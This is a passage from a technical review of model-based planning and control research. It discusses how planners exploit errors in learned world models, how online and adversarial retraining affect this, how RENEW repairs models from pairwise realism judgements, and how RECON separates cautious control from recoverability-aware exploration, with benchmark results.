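On PointMaze, the online method lowered the cross-entropy planner's success rate from 90% to 62%. The new data came from the gradient-based planner, so they may not have covered the plans that the cross-entropy planner tends to select. Forgetting is another possible cause, because the published algorithm appears to retrain the model on the new trajectories alone, whereas Ross and Bagnell keep the old data. With replanning, however, the online method did at least as well as the original model on all three tasks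 with both planners.

The adversarial method helped the gradient-based planner on every task. With replanning, that planner matched or beat the cross-entropy planner running on the original model, and computed a plan in less than a tenth of the time. The evidence that the method reduced exploitation is weaker. The cross-entropy planner, which does not use gradients, improved on PushT but did slightly worse on the other two tasks. This suggests that much of the gradient-based planner's improvement came from smoother predictions, which make a gradient-based search easier. However, Parthasarathy and colleagues found on PushT that the original model was less accurate on planned trajectories than on expert ones, and that both methods removed this gap.

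Adversarial training may also make the model somewhat less precise, because it trains the model to predict the same result for slightly different actions. That is a reasonable approximation for most pushes, but not for one that stops the block just short of the table's edge.

### Repairing a model from human judgements

People can sometimes see that a prediction is wrong without testing it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using such judgements to correct a world model. The method is meant for people who may not know how to perform a task but can tell, for example, that an object should not pass through a wall.

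A person compares two predicted transitions and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism. Someone judging success might prefer a path that reaches the goal by going through the wall, which would reinforce the error. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p and q, training treats

p / (p + q)

as the chance that the person picks the transition with probability p. If the model gives a move through the wall a probability of 0.6 and a stop at the wall 0.2, this formula puts the chance that the person picks the move at 75%. When the person picks the stop, training makes the stop more likely relative to the move.

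A single comparison carries little information. With randomly chosen questions, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million answers to train a model from scratch to about the same accuracy as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW instead starts from a trained ensemble and mostly uses questions about situations where its networks' predictions differ. With 1,600 answers, it raised transition accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10-by-10 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20-by-20 mazes. Random questions gave 93.2% in both.

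Choosing the questions well also protected what the model had already learned. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on 100,000 answers to random questions raised the average prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

In these experiments, a program that knew the correct transitions gave all the answers, so the results do not show how well people would do. A 10-by-10 maze has at most 400 combinations of cell and direction, so 1,600 answers average at least four for each. An accuracy of 97.2% would still leave up to about 11 wrong transitions, and one false gap in a wall is enough for a planner to exploit. The main experiments measured accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner still exploits the repaired model. RENEW also rarely queries transitions where all its networks make the same error, because it finds no disagreement there.

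### Separating cautious control from data collection

The penalised planner of Boney and colleagues stopped improving partly because it avoided the situations its model needed to learn about. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using separate policies for control and data collection. Its method, RECON, learns to imitate an expert without a task reward, and a discriminator network scores how closely behaviour resembles the expert's.

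The main policy maximises

resemblance to the expert − 10 × disagreement

where disagreement is the spread of an ensemble's predictions. A second policy, the explorer, maximises

resemblance to the expert + 10 × disagreement × recoverability.

To estimate recoverability, RECON runs the main policy in the model for five steps from the explorer's final imagined state. The score is high if the main policy's behaviour resembles the expert's again in any of the last three steps. The explorer therefore seeks unfamiliar situations from which the main policy should be able to recover. In a full 500-step training episode, the explorer acts in 15 bursts of 10 steps, and the main policy acts for the remaining 350. Only the main policy runs at deployment.

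The table compares RECON with CMIL, which has the same kind of cautious main policy but uses it to collect all the data. The last two columns show results under a delay that neither method was trained on. Hopper and Walker are scored by return and the other tasks by success rate.

| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, with delay | RECON, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
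| Walker | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Close a tap | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Press a handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer a nail | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-Maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| PointMaze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

Each figure averages only three training runs, so small differences mean little. The large gains on PointMaze, Walker and the tap are better evidence that exploration can help a cautious policy. In PointMaze, CMIL's agent often drifted into a wall at a turn, and its data covered few ways of recovering. RECON collected more data near the expert's path, and its model had 38% lower prediction error on expert trajectories.

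Chen and colleagues also tested an explorer that sought disagreement without regard to recoverability. It learned about as quickly at first but did worse later, especially on Walker and PointMaze. It apparently used up trials on unfamiliar situations far from the expert's behaviour, which taught the model little that the main policy needed.

The learned model also predicts which states are recoverable. If it wrongly predicts that the arm can pull a block back from the edge of the table, the explorer may push the block there and lose it. All eight tasks were simulated, so such mistakes wasted only training time.
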